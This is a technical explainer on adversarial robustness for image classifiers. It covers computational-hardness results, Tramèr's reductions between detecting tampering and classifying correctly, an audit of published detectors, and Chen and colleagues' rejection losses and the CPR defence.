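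Suppose a learner's adversarial risk is at most α against computationally bounded attackers and at least β against unlimited ones. Suppose also that the difference β − α is noticeable, meaning at least 1 divided by some polynomial in n, and that examples are easy to generate and distances easy to check. Then, by the theorem, one can efficiently generate formulas that almost always have a solution, but no computationally bounded algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding one. NP therefore contains problems that are hard on average, not only in rare cases.

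In the proof, one trains a hypothesis, draws a fresh pair (x, y) and writes a formula stating that x′ wins the attack game, so any solution is a successful attack. With the figures from the earlier example, at least 60% of these formulas have a solution, but computationally bounded attackers can solve at most about 2% of them.

These formulas are not yet hard enough, because 40% may have no solution and attackers can still solve a few. Combining them addresses both problems. For example, a task could consist of 1,000 formulas and require solutions to at least 310, since 31% is halfway between 2% and 60%. About 600 have solutions, so the task is almost always possible. An attacker with limited computation solves about 20 on average, so it can reach 310 on at most 20/310, or about 6.5%, of attempts. Requiring success on many independent batches makes the attacker's chance of success negligible.

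Proving such a gap for a real classifier without an unproved assumption would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and if it equaled NP, a computationally bounded attacker could find a harmful change whenever one existed.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether the gap also implies that one-way functions exist. With a one-way function, one can generate a hard problem together with its solution by choosing an input and computing the output. The process in the proof generates formulas without their solutions, which is less useful for cryptography.

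### From signed inputs to ordinary images

Both constructions change the task so that its inputs carry signatures. Garg and colleagues leave open whether limits on computation could also protect a classifier on a natural task, such as recognising ordinary images. They argue that their result is still relevant because it was the first proof that computational hardness can help a classifier. The number of ways to change a long input is exponentially large, so similar gaps may exist elsewhere. They also suggest that methods for certifying robustness, which usually assume an unlimited attacker, could give better guarantees if they assumed a computationally bounded one.

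The signed classifier needs an encoded key attached to every input, but anyone who can attach one could attach an encoded copy of x instead. The classifier would decode the copy, apply h to it and ignore the rest. As long as the attacker couldn't change more bits than the code can correct, the adversarial risk would be α even against attackers with unlimited computation, without any flag. The signed classifier is therefore more useful as evidence that a gap can exist than as a practical defence.

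Real systems sign images, usually to establish where they came from. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes doing this in the camera's hardware, between the sensor and the processor. C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin, also allows signing in software, but the paper points out that such a signature can authenticate only the data the software receives. If someone substitutes a false image before that point, the software will sign it. Signing at the sensor prevents this, but a camera would still produce a valid signature for a photograph of a road sign with an attacker's sticker on it.

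Cropping or compressing a signed photograph invalidates its signature, so a classifier that checked signatures would raise false alarms on harmless images, and the two scores would differ again. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes PhotoProof, a system that produces a cryptographic proof that an image comes from a signed original through permitted edits, such as cropping, rotation or a change in brightness. This would avoid many false alarms, but the classifier would have to label every permitted edit correctly. If brightening a photograph is enough to fool h, an attacker could submit the brightened version with a valid proof.

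*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) protects a tampering detector with a secret string of bits. The attacker knows the rest of the design but has to treat the secret as a random draw from several plausible distributions. The secret limits what the attacker knows, whereas the signed classifier limits only what the attacker can compute. The classifier's public verification key determines which signatures are valid, but finding a valid signature would take the attacker too long.

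Computational hardness can also help an attacker. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes earlier work showing that an adversary can plant a backdoor in a classifier that its users cannot feasibly detect. The adversary can then control the classifier's output with tiny changes to the input. The attack game rules this out because the challenger trains the hypothesis.

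For natural tasks, it may be possible to learn robust classifiers without relying on limits on the attacker's computation. Degwekar and colleagues prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, then one-way functions exist. Under some further conditions, the task also yields a form of public-key cryptography. They would be very surprised if tasks such as image classification yielded cryptography. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have efficient robust learners that researchers have yet to discover.

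Lange and colleagues give such a learner for inputs that follow a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution. They compare it with classifiers for which an input lies within distance r of the boundary between labels with probability at most Kr, for some constant K. Their algorithm finds a hypothesis whose standard risk is at most ε above the lowest that any such classifier achieves. The probability that an attacker with budget r can change the hypothesis's answer is at most a constant times Kr. Both guarantees hold against attackers with unlimited computation.

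For small budgets, the running time is roughly d to the power K²/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. With K = 1 and ε = 10%, the exponent is about 100. The running time is polynomial in d, so the algorithm is efficient in theory, but it would be far too slow for images with thousands of pixels. Lange and colleagues write that robustness for modern large-scale systems "remains far from reach".

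## Whether detecting tampering is easier than classifying correctly

The signed classifier's flags stop only attackers with limited computation. Most researchers who build detectors want flags that stop every attack within the budget. Tramèr proved that, if we ignore how much computation is needed, such detection is easier than classifying altered inputs correctly by only a factor of two in the budget. Many of these researchers expect detection to be easier because noticing that an image looks wrong seems easier than working out what it originally showed.

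Tramèr introduces the result with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A never flags an image as tampered with, and is 90% accurate when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 4/255. Defence B can flag images and achieves 90% at 8/255, with false alarms counted as failures. The best real accuracy at 4/255 was then about 79%, so most researchers would have doubted defence A. They would have found defence B harder to judge, because there were no long-standing detectors to compare it with. Yet the two claims are equivalent, except that turning one defence into the other may be computationally infeasible.

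### From a detector to a classifier

In this section, a detector is a hypothesis that can flag inputs, and a classifier is one that cannot. If a detector has standard risk α and, at distance ε, adversarial risk β (including false alarms), then by Tramèr's first theorem (Theorem 4) it can be converted into a classifier with standard risk at most α and, at distance ε/2, adversarial risk at most β.

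The classifier receives an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered, and works as follows.

1. It runs the detector on x̂ and returns the detector's label if there is one.
2. If the detector flags x̂, it searches every input within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

The five-fold repetition code from the previous section is a small example. The only untampered inputs are 00000, with label 0, and 11111, with label 1. The detector accepts these two strings and flags all others, so an attacker who can flip up to four bits never gets a wrong label accepted. The classifier can correct up to two flips by searching for an untampered string within two flips of the input. If the attacker changes 00000 to 01001, it finds 00000 and returns 0. No classifier could correct three flips,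 because 00111 is within three flips of both untampered strings and can have only one label. Tramèr points out the standard fact that a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

To prove the theorem in general, suppose the classifier returns a wrong label for some x̂ within ε/2 of an untampered input x. This can happen in three ways.

- **The detector accepted x̂ and gave it the wrong label.** Since x̂ is within ε of x, the detector also fails on x.
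- **The detector flagged x̂, and the search found an accepted input x′ with the wrong label.** The distance from x to x̂ is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from x̂ to x′. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x, so the detector fails on x again.
- **The search found nothing, and the random label was wrong.** The detector must have flagged every input within ε/2 of x̂. One of those inputs is x itself, so the detector raises a false alarm on x.

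The classifier therefore fails only on inputs where the detector fails too, which gives the bound of β. The bound on standard risk holds because the classifier copies the detector's label whenever the detector returns one.

### Why false alarms have to count

The third case works only because a false alarm counts as a failure. The single-rule score does not count false alarms as failures, so the theorem would be false under that score. A detector that flags every input has a single-rule score of 0 at every distance, so the theorem would imply that every task has a classifier no attack could fool. But the classifier built from this detector would return a random label every time, and with ten equally common classes it would be wrong on 90% of inputs.

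The same problem affects less extreme detectors. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the two-case score was 8.5% and the single-rule score was 4%. The theorem guarantees a classifier with adversarial risk of at most 8.5% at half the distance. It cannot guarantee 4%, because the single-rule score leaves out 45 false alarms, and the search might find no accepted input near any of them.

### From a classifier to a detector

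Tramèr's second theorem (Theorem 5) goes in the other direction, from classifier to detector. Given a classifier whose adversarial risk is β at distance ε/2, one can build a detector whose standard risk and adversarial risk at distance ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it flags x̂; otherwise, it returns the classifier's label for x̂.

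This lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which the first theorem does not do. The detector returns the correct label for an untampered x only if the classifier gives that label to everything within ε/2, so the detector's ordinary accuracy equals the classifier's accuracy under attack. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is 93.68% accurate on ordinary images and 73.71% accurate under attack at 8/255. If we treat the measured 73.71% as exact, the detector built from this model works at 16/255 but is only 73.71% accurate on ordinary images. It wrongly flags about 20% of images as tampered, all of which the original model labelled correctly.

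To prove the second theorem, suppose the detector accepts a wrong label at some x̂ within ε of x. The detector found no other label within ε/2 of x̂, so the classifier gives the same wrong label to every input in that range. This includes the midpoint between x and x̂, which is also within ε/2 of x, so an attacker could have used it to fool the classifier.

Tramèr states the theorem for an arbitrary metric, but this proof needs a halfway point, and some metrics don't have one. Under Hamming distance, no string lies halfway between two strings that differ in one bit. Suppose the label is the parity of a string, and the classifier computes parity perfectly. At distance 1/2 the attacker can't change anything, so the adversarial risk is 0%. The detector searches only the input itself, so it never raises a flag. Flipping one bit therefore always causes an undetected error, and the adversarial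 risk at distance 1 is 100%, although the theorem implies it should be 0%.

For Hamming distance, one can repair the theorem by rounding ε/2 up to a whole number in both the search and the classifier's guarantee. With Euclidean distance or the limit per colour value, halfway points always exist if pixel values can be fractions.

The first theorem needs only the triangle inequality, which every metric satisfies, but some natural ways of measuring an attack are not metrics. Tramèr gives the example of an adversarial patch, such as a sticker, whose size is the number of adjacent pixels it covers. Two small stickers in opposite corners of an image do not make one sticker of twice the size, so neither theorem applies.

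### What the reduction leaves open

The classifier in the first theorem may have to search up to about 10²⁹³¹ inputs for a CIFAR-10 image and a search radius of 4/255, because each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine options. The detector is usually a neural network, and no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an input it accepts whenever one exists. The theorem therefore specifies a classifier that nobody could run in practice.

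The theorem does not contradict the hardness results of Garg and colleagues, because those results concern efficient classifiers and the classifier built here may be inefficient.

The signed classifier also fails to meet the theorem's main condition. Tramèr's definition of risk counts any accepted wrong label within the budget, even if no attacker could feasibly find it. The signed classifier therefore has high risk, because valid signatures for altered inputs exist. Considering only attackers with limited computation doesn't fix the argument, because the search in step 2 has unlimited computation. It could find a forged signature that no feasible attacker would find, and return the wrong label.

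Tramèr thinks unlimited computation probably wouldn't make robust classification of ordinary images easier, because the limit seems to be data, but he knows of no proof either way. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial task, robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, networks trained to withstand attack can reach 100% accuracy under attack on their training images but do much worse on new ones.

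Both constructions use an already trained model and need no extra data. Tramèr therefore argues that a claim of robust detection at ε should surprise us as much as a claim of robust classification at ε/2. This is a reason to check a detection claim closely, but it doesn't prove the claim wrong.

The first theorem also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. For some tasks, any classifier with a standard risk of at most α must have an adversarial risk of at least β at distance ε. A detector with the same standard risk must then have an adversarial risk of at least β at distance 2ε. (The paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

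### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check the claims made for 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021. Where a paper did not report an adversarial risk that included false alarms, Tramèr used the upper limit mentioned earlier, which is the sum of the false-positive rate (false alarms), the false-negative rate (missed attacks) and the underlying classifier's standard risk. The limit holds because a detector can fail on an input only if it flags the original, the classifier mislabels the original, or an attack gets through.

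The calculation requires both error rates at the same threshold. Some papers report only the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Tramèr could not derive a useful limit from AUC. The main results table of *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses it.

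The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more accurate under attack than the best known at the time, usually by a wide margin. The table shows six of the 14 comparisons, including the two exceptions.

| Images | Distance ε | Detector's implied accuracy at ε | Best classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.9, Euclidean | At least 74% | 0% |
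| CIFAR-10 | 2.9, Euclidean | At least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0, Euclidean | At least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | At least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per colour value | At least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 per colour value | At least 30% | 55% |

The second row is a detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019. Its accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9 implies a classifier that is 75% accurate at 1.45, where the best actual classifier was 30% accurate. Either the work contained a large, unreported advance in classification, or the detector was weaker than it seemed.

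Tramèr mainly blames the choice of attacks. Most of the papers tested their detectors on fixed attacks that did not try to avoid detection, so the measured false-negative rate may be too low. The sum is therefore not a reliable upper limit. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

Some papers designed attacks against their own detectors, but the attacks were probably too weak. For the MNIST detector in the first row, for example, the distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which the detector could not flag without also flagging ordinary 8s.

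The comparison figures date from 2021, so current ones are better for checking a new detector. On CIFAR-10, a detector tested at 16/255 would now have to beat 73.71%, the robust accuracy of RobustBench's leading model at 8/255, to imply an advance in classification.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed on a given share of inputs, so its figures don't depend on the choice of attack. In 2021, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison was 39% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. By the second theorem, this implies that a detector with 39% accuracy exists at 8/255, though it may be inefficient. An efficient certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues had just published reached 37% at 8/255. When the distances were doubled, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

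The close match supports the view that flagging inputs roughly doubles the distance a defence can cover. As Tramèr acknowledges, this evidence is weaker than it looks because unlimited computation helps with certification, since one can certify any robust classifier by checking every point in the ball.

### Detectors in late 2026

Detection papers from October and November 2026 differ widely in what they guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that one of its detectors catches every successful attack within a budget. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) guarantees a low rate of false alarms. The secret-based detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* has a probabilistic guarantee that depends on several assumptions. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) offers no guarantee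 but tests its detector against attackers who know how the detector works.

| Paper | What it guarantees | False alarms | Whether the headline figure includes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Detection of every successful attack within the budget, for one type of network | 10.5% to 95%, depending on the budget | No, the paper reports them beside it |
| Wan and Yang | At most 0.1% false alarms, with 95% confidence | 0.027% | No, the paper reports them beside it |
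| *Provable Adversarial Detection* | A gap between ordinary and attacked images, under stated assumptions | About 1.6% in one test | Yes, as part of overall accuracy |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Nothing | 5.1% to 5.6% | No, the paper sets a target of 5% and reports the rate separately |

**Certified detection.** Zhang and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much a network's scores can change for a given change in the input. A change of Euclidean size ε can shift the difference between two labels' scores by at most √2·L·ε. A successful attack must first erase the correct label's lead, so the wrong label's lead can't exceed √2·L·ε. A detector that flags every image whose top label leads by √2·L·ε or less will therefore catch every successful attack.

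The detector also flags ordinary images with small leads. On CIFAR-10, using a network called SortNet whose design keeps L at 1, the false-alarm rate is 10.5% for a budget of 0.1, 31.5% for 0.3, 58.5% for 0.5 and 95% for 1.0. (The paper's discussion gives 35–41% for a budget of 0.5, but those figures belong to its approximate detectors.)

Some of these false alarms come from a strict definition. Zhang and colleagues require the detector to catch attacks even on images that it would have flagged unaltered. Tramèr's definition already counts those images as failures, so half the threshold is enough. An attack can shift the correct label's lead by at most √2·L·ε. If an unaltered image passes, its correct label leads by more than half that amount, so the attack can only give a wrong label a lead of less than half, and the detector flags the result. The SortNet detector built for a budget of 0.5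 would therefore also stop every attack at distance 1.0 on the images it labels correctly, with 58.5% false alarms instead of 95%.

For most networks, nobody can compute a useful value of L, so Zhang and colleagues also estimate it separately for each image. Their simpler approximate detector reduces to attacking the incoming image within the budget and flagging it if its label changes. This is the construction in Tramèr's second theorem, but with a ten-step attack instead of an exhaustive search and a radius of ε instead of ε/2. The false-alarm rate is therefore the share of ordinary images on which the attack succeeds. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, it is 15.3% for a budget of 0.05 and 92.7% for a budget of 0.5. Training the network to withstand attack reduces the 92.7% to 29.8%.

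These approximate detectors also come with certificates, but each certificate covers only one original image and one altered version of it, so a different alteration could still go undetected. For the simpler detector on CIFAR-10, between 63% and 83% of successful attacks met the condition for a certificate. When the attacker instead made the wrong label's lead as large as possible, only 3% to 24% met it, although the detector still flagged all of these attacks. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1, 12.6% of these stronger attacks got past the simpler detector.

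Wan and Yang's detector protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It combines three scores from CLIP's internal layers and flags an image only if a separate linear classifier agrees. They set the threshold using 50,000 ordinary images to limit false alarms, and their guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source. In the main test, the detector caught 99.97% of successful attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 ordinary images.

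All of those attacks targeted only CLIP and were not designed to evade the detector. If the results also held against the best attacker at the tested distance of 3/255, the first theorem would give a classifier that kept nearly all of CLIP's ordinary accuracy at 1.5/255, even though CLIP itself was never changed to withstand attack. Tramèr was suspicious of the earlier detectors because their results had implications like this one. Wan and Yang limit their conclusion to the attacks they tested, which is all the evidence supports.

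*Provable Adversarial Detection* includes a theorem that ordinary and attacked images differ by at least some gap in a measured quantity. But the formula for the gap allows it to be zero, and the guarantee on errors applies only when it is positive. The headline figure is the detector's accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images, which is 97.8% against a standard multi-step attack on CIFAR-10. The detector caught 97.2% of the attacks. With equal numbers of each kind of image, these figures imply that it also flagged about 1.6% of the ordinary ones.

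Such an average can hide a poor result on either kind of image, and it depends on the proportion of each. It is also weak evidence about attackers who know the secret. In a separate test, the detection rate fell from 86.7% when the attacker knew none of the secret to 55.17% when the attacker knew all of it. The lower figure matters for Tramèr's theorems because they count every accepted wrong label within the budget, whatever the attacker knows.

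Vashagh and Razavi-Far train a second network, the verifier, on attacks designed to fool both it and the original classifier. The system flags an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 57.2% of attacks on the whole system got through, with 5.55% false alarms. When attacked directly, four older kinds of detector missed 97% to 100% of attacks across three datasets. In one comparison, a verifier trained without such attacks missed 99.8% of them. Their *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts detectors from one network to another, also uses attacks of this kind for its final evaluation.

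The verifier's results easily pass Tramèr's check. The classifier's standard risk is 7.02%, so the three rates sum to 69.8%, which implies an accuracy under attack of at least 30.2%. By the first theorem, this corresponds to a classifier with 30.2% accuracy under attack at 4/255, far below the 79% that researchers had already reached in 2021. The true figure could be lower, since a different attack might succeed more often. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured the change by Euclidean distance instead, with a limit of 3.0, 95.6% of attacks got through.

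## Charging for a rejection by the size of the change

Under both Tramèr's measure and the two-case score, the penalty for flagging an image drops from 1 to 0 once the attacker changes anything, even one pixel by one shade of grey. A hypothesis can therefore score well by accepting unaltered ordinary images and flagging almost everything near them.

Chen and colleagues found that one published defence comes close to doing this. They tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), Stutz, Hein and Schiele's method for flagging low-confidence inputs, on MNIST's handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change each by up to 0.4. CCAT flagged only 1.82% of the unaltered digits and had an accuracy of 75.50% by Tramèr's measure, which gives a two-case score of 24.5%. But for 99.30% of the test digits, a change of at most 0.02 per pixel, or about five shades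 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, could make CCAT flag them. These are worst-case changes, so random noise of the same size might cause far fewer flags.

CCAT's training probably explains this. For an image altered by r, the network learns to put a weight of (1 − r/0.3)¹⁰ on the correct label and to spread the rest evenly over all ten labels. At r = 0.02 the weight is about 0.50, so the target confidence in the correct label is only about 55%. Stutz and colleagues wanted confidence to fall steeply because that makes altered images easy to reject. If the threshold for flagging is above 55%, a network that has learned this target will flag these barely altered digits too.

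### A charge that falls with distance

Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that flags a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car may be unable to determine how to react, and a person may have to adjust the speed. An attacker who can trigger flags with such small changes can disrupt the system without getting a wrong label accepted.

They therefore charge for a flag according to the size of the change that caused it. A rejection loss function ℓ(r) gives the cost, between 0 and 1, of flagging an input at distance r from the original. The cost never rises with r, because a classifier should be able to label a slightly altered input, whereas a flag may be the best it can do after a large change. They use two forms:

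- **Step loss.** A flag costs 1 if r is at most α₀ε and nothing beyond that, where ε is the budget and α₀ is a fraction between 0 and 1.
- **Ramp loss.** A flag costs (1 − r/ε)ᵗ. With t = 1 and a budget of 8/255, a flag costs 0.75 after a change of 2/255 and 0.25 after a change of 6/255. A larger t makes the cost fall faster at first.

The total robust loss is the average, over untampered inputs, of the highest loss the attacker can cause on each. An accepted wrong label anywhere within the budget has a loss of 1, a flag at distance r from the original input has a loss of ℓ(r), and a correct label has a loss of 0. Only an evaluator with the original input can compute r, so the classifier must decide whether to raise a flag without knowing it.

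### The curve of robust error

The right charge depends on the application, and the people who train a classifier may not know it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a whole curve, from which anyone can calculate the loss for their own charge. Its height R(α) is the share of inputs on which the attacker can do at least one of the following:

- get any output other than the correct label with a change of at most αε;
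- get an accepted wrong label with a change of at most ε.

At α = 0, the first condition covers only the unaltered input, so R(0) is Tramèr's robust risk with detection. At α = 1, every flag within the budget is an error, so R(1) is the ordinary robust error. R(α) never decreases as α goes from 0 to 1, and it is constant for a classifier that never flags an input.

Their Lemma 1 applies when the charge is 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 by the full budget:

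total robust loss = −∫₀¹ R(α) dℓ(αε).

This is a weighted average of the curve's height, with the most weight where the charge falls fastest. A step loss falls all at once, so the total loss is R(α₀). A ramp with t = 1 falls evenly, so the total loss is the area under the curve.

In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the two-case score was 8.5%. Suppose the attacker can also cause flags on 500 of the inputs that this score counts as safe. Causing a flag takes a quarter of the budget for 200 of them and three quarters for the other 300.

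| What the attacker can achieve | Inputs | Cost of each with t = 1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error with no change | 70 | 1 | 70 |
| An accepted wrong label, by changing a correctly labelled input | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| A flag at a quarter of the budget | 200 | 0.75 | 150 |
| A flag at three quarters of the budget | 300 | 0.25 | 75 |
| Nothing | 415 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **310 (31%)** |

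The area under the curve gives the same total loss. The curve's height is 8.5% over the first quarter of the budget, 28.5% over the middle half and 58.5% over the last quarter, so the area is 2.125% + 14.25% + 14.625% = 31%. With a step loss that penalizes rejections of changes up to half the budget, the total would be 28.5%.

### When the loss can fall below standard risk

If flagging an unchanged input has a loss of 1, the total robust loss is never below standard risk, because an attacker who leaves every input unchanged already causes a loss of 1 on each input that h mislabels or flags.

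Now suppose that a flag on an unchanged input costs c, which is less than 1. In the earlier notation, s − t is the share of inputs that are false alarms the attacker cannot turn into accepted wrong labels. Each of these now costs c. Changing the input first would not help the attacker, because the charge never rises with distance. Let k be the average cost, over all inputs, of the flags the attacker causes on correctly labelled inputs. From a more general formula that Chen and colleagues prove (Lemma 2), we get

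total robust loss = Risk(h) + g + k − (1 − c)(s − t),

where g is still the share of correctly labelled inputs that the attacker can convert. The loss is below standard risk when g + k is less than (1 − c)(s − t). If all flags are free, c and k are both zero and the formula gives the single-rule score.

In the example, g is 1.5% and s − t is 4.5%. If flags on changed inputs add nothing to the loss, the order reverses whenever c is below two thirds. At c = 0.5, the loss is 6.25%, below the standard risk of 7%. But if we halve the whole ramp instead, flags on changed inputs add 11.25%, bringing the loss to 17.5%, so a low charge at distance zero does not always reverse the order.

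*Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani, 2024) cites Chen and colleagues but charges a fixed penalty d, below 0.5, for a flag at any distance. This follows an older tradition of fixed penalties for abstaining, which *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970. A hypothesis that flags every input then has an adversarial loss of d, but its standard risk is 1 if flags count as full errors. If standard risk also charges d for a flag, adversarial risk is again at least as large as standard risk, because leaving the input unchanged gives the same loss in both calculations.

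Shah and colleagues focus mainly on training. They prove that for linear classifiers with two labels, no convex training loss is calibrated to their fixed-cost loss, so minimising a convex loss may not minimise the fixed-cost loss. Their experiments use only artificial data.

### How much flags can gain

A charge for small changes also reduces the advantage that detection has over classification. Chen and colleagues start with any two-label classifier f that never raises a flag. They build a new one that flags every input within δε of a point where f changes its answer and otherwise returns f's label. By their Theorem 1, the new classifier's R(α) is at most the adversarial risk of f at a budget of

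ε × max(α + δ, 1 − δ).

The two terms correspond to the two ways the new classifier can fail.

1. A change of at most αε leads to a flag. The altered input is then within δε of a point where f changes its answer, so the original is within (α + δ)ε of one.
2. A change of at most ε leads to an accepted wrong label. As in the proof of Tramèr's second theorem, f must then give the same wrong label to a point nearer the original, here at most (1 − δ)ε away.

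A larger δ makes it harder for an attacker to get a wrong label accepted but easier to cause a flag. For a step loss, the bound is best at δ = (1 − α₀)/2, which gives a budget of (1 + α₀)/2 times ε. This budget is ε/2 at α₀ = 0, as in Tramèr's second theorem, and 3ε/4 at α₀ = 0.5. At α₀ = 1 it is ε, so flags bring no gain.

Suppose the budget is 8/255, and f labels every ordinary input correctly, with each input more than 6/255 from the boundary between labels. With δ = 1/4, the new classifier flags anything within 2/255 of the boundary. It labels every input correctly after a change of up to 4/255, and after a larger change within the budget it either returns the correct label or flags the input. It therefore has zero loss under any step loss with α₀ up to 0.5, whereas f fails on every input less than 8/255 from the boundary.

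No other way of placing flags can improve on this budget in general. Suppose two inputs with different labels are (1 + α)ε apart, and consider the point on the line between them that is αε from the first and ε from the second. The first input is safe only if the classifier gives this point the first input's label. But that label is wrong for the second input, and the classifier has not flagged the point, so it must fail on at least one of the two inputs.

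### Consistent prediction-based rejection

Chen and colleagues turned this construction into a practical defence called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). It starts with a network trained to withstand attack. CPR searches a small region around each input for a point that the network labels differently, and flags the input if it finds one. The search takes 10 or 20 gradient steps, so each prediction needs much more computation than usual. The search radius is 0.1 on MNIST and 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) on CIFAR-10, chosen so that CPR would flag about 1% and 5%, respectively, of the ordinary images the network labels correctly.

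Their 2023 experiments ran the attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. Some attacks searched for small changes that get an image flagged, and others searched anywhere within the budget for changes that produce an accepted wrong label. They counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded on it. These attacks were stronger than the one in the CCAT paper. By Tramèr's measure, CCAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 was 38.2% under the earlier attack and 8.8% under the new ones.

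The table compares the total robust losses of CCAT and two defences built on TRADES, a training method that rewards a network for giving similar answers before and after an attack. One of the two flags low-confidence inputs and the other uses CPR.

| Images and budget | Defence | Flags free after any change | Full charge up to 5% of the budget | Ramp with t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | TRADES with confidence threshold | 6.0% | 6.1% | 9.5% |
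| | CCAT | 16.8% | 92.6% | 97.2% |
| | TRADES with CPR | 4.2% | 4.2% | 29.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | TRADES with confidence threshold | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | CCAT | 24.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| | TRADES with CPR | 13.3% | 13.3% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES with confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| | CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 99.2% |
| | TRADES with CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 45.7% |

On MNIST at 0.4, CCAT does far better than the confidence threshold when rejecting a changed input adds nothing to the loss. Almost all of this advantage disappears when rejections after changes of up to 0.02 add to the loss. CPR's loss hardly changes, because most of its rejections come after larger changes.

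The theorem explains why CPR still works at 0.4, although the underlying network was trained only on changes of up to 0.3. To get a wrong label accepted, an attacker needs a point at least 0.1 beyond the boundary, so the network only has to withstand changes of up to 0.3. Without flags, the network's error rate against changes of that size is 10.7%. CPR's error rate is slightly higher, at 13.3%, which is possible because its search can miss points that an exhaustive search would find.

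On CIFAR-10, 5% of the budget is 0.4/255, less than the difference between adjacent shades in an ordinary image file, so the charge in that column applies to changes too small for a stored image to contain. Charging for changes up to 20% of the budget, or 1.6/255, is more realistic, and CPR's loss is then 42.9%, still below the 51.3% of images on which the same network without flags fails under attack. However, CPR raises the standard risk from 17.9% to about 22%.

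CPR does worse when flags after large changes are penalized heavily. On MNIST at 0.3, the confidence threshold does better than CPR on ramps with t = 1, 2 or 3, and worse only at t = 4. The network can label most digits correctly even after large changes, so many of CPR's flags are unnecessary. If every flag within the budget carries a penalty of 1, the attacker succeeds against TRADES with CPR on at least 99.6% of digits, compared with 10.7% for the same network without flags. On CIFAR-10 the difference is much smaller, at least 54.1% with CPR compared with 51.3% without flags.

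### When a detected attack should be free

Stutz and colleagues take the opposite view, that a classifier succeeds when it rejects an altered input. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) uses a similar rule for a learner that receives inputs one at a time. In each round, an adversary decides whether to corrupt the input, and abstaining counts as an error only if the adversary left it alone. The size of the corruption does not affect how abstentions are scored.

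A third position is that a classifier should reject the inputs it would get wrong, whether or not anyone has altered them. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, because networks trained to withstand attack already label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and rejecting every attacked image would discard those correct labels. This supports penalizing unnecessary rejections, but it gives no reason for the penalty to depend on the size of the change, since rejecting a correctly labeled input is as wasteful after a large change as after a small one.

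Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, also want classifiers to keep accepting altered inputs that they can label correctly. Their benchmark measures how errors grow as a classifier accepts more inputs, with no penalty based on the size of the change. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, classifiers trained with three existing methods could accept only 18% to 26% of images while keeping the risk at 5%. However, AutoAttack is designed to change the label, not to cause rejections. An attacker who aimed for rejections might make these classifiers reject many more images, and the curve of robust error measures that weakness.

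Letting a model reject altered inputs without a charge suits a system where any alteration is evidence of an attack and refusing to answer does little harm. A bank that checks identity photographs might be glad to reject every altered one, however small the change, if honest customers' photographs arrive unaltered. A charge for rejecting small changes better suits tasks such as reading traffic signs, where compression or dirt on a lens often alters inputs slightly, or where the attacker benefits from the refusal itself.

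Even on an unchanged input, a flag may be less harmful than a wrong label. Chen and colleagues write that abstaining is often much safer than a wrong decision in a self-driving car, but their step and ramp losses charge as much for flagging an unchanged sign as for misreading it. Someone who thinks this is too harsh can lower the charge, as long as the standard risk uses the same charge for flags on unchanged inputs.

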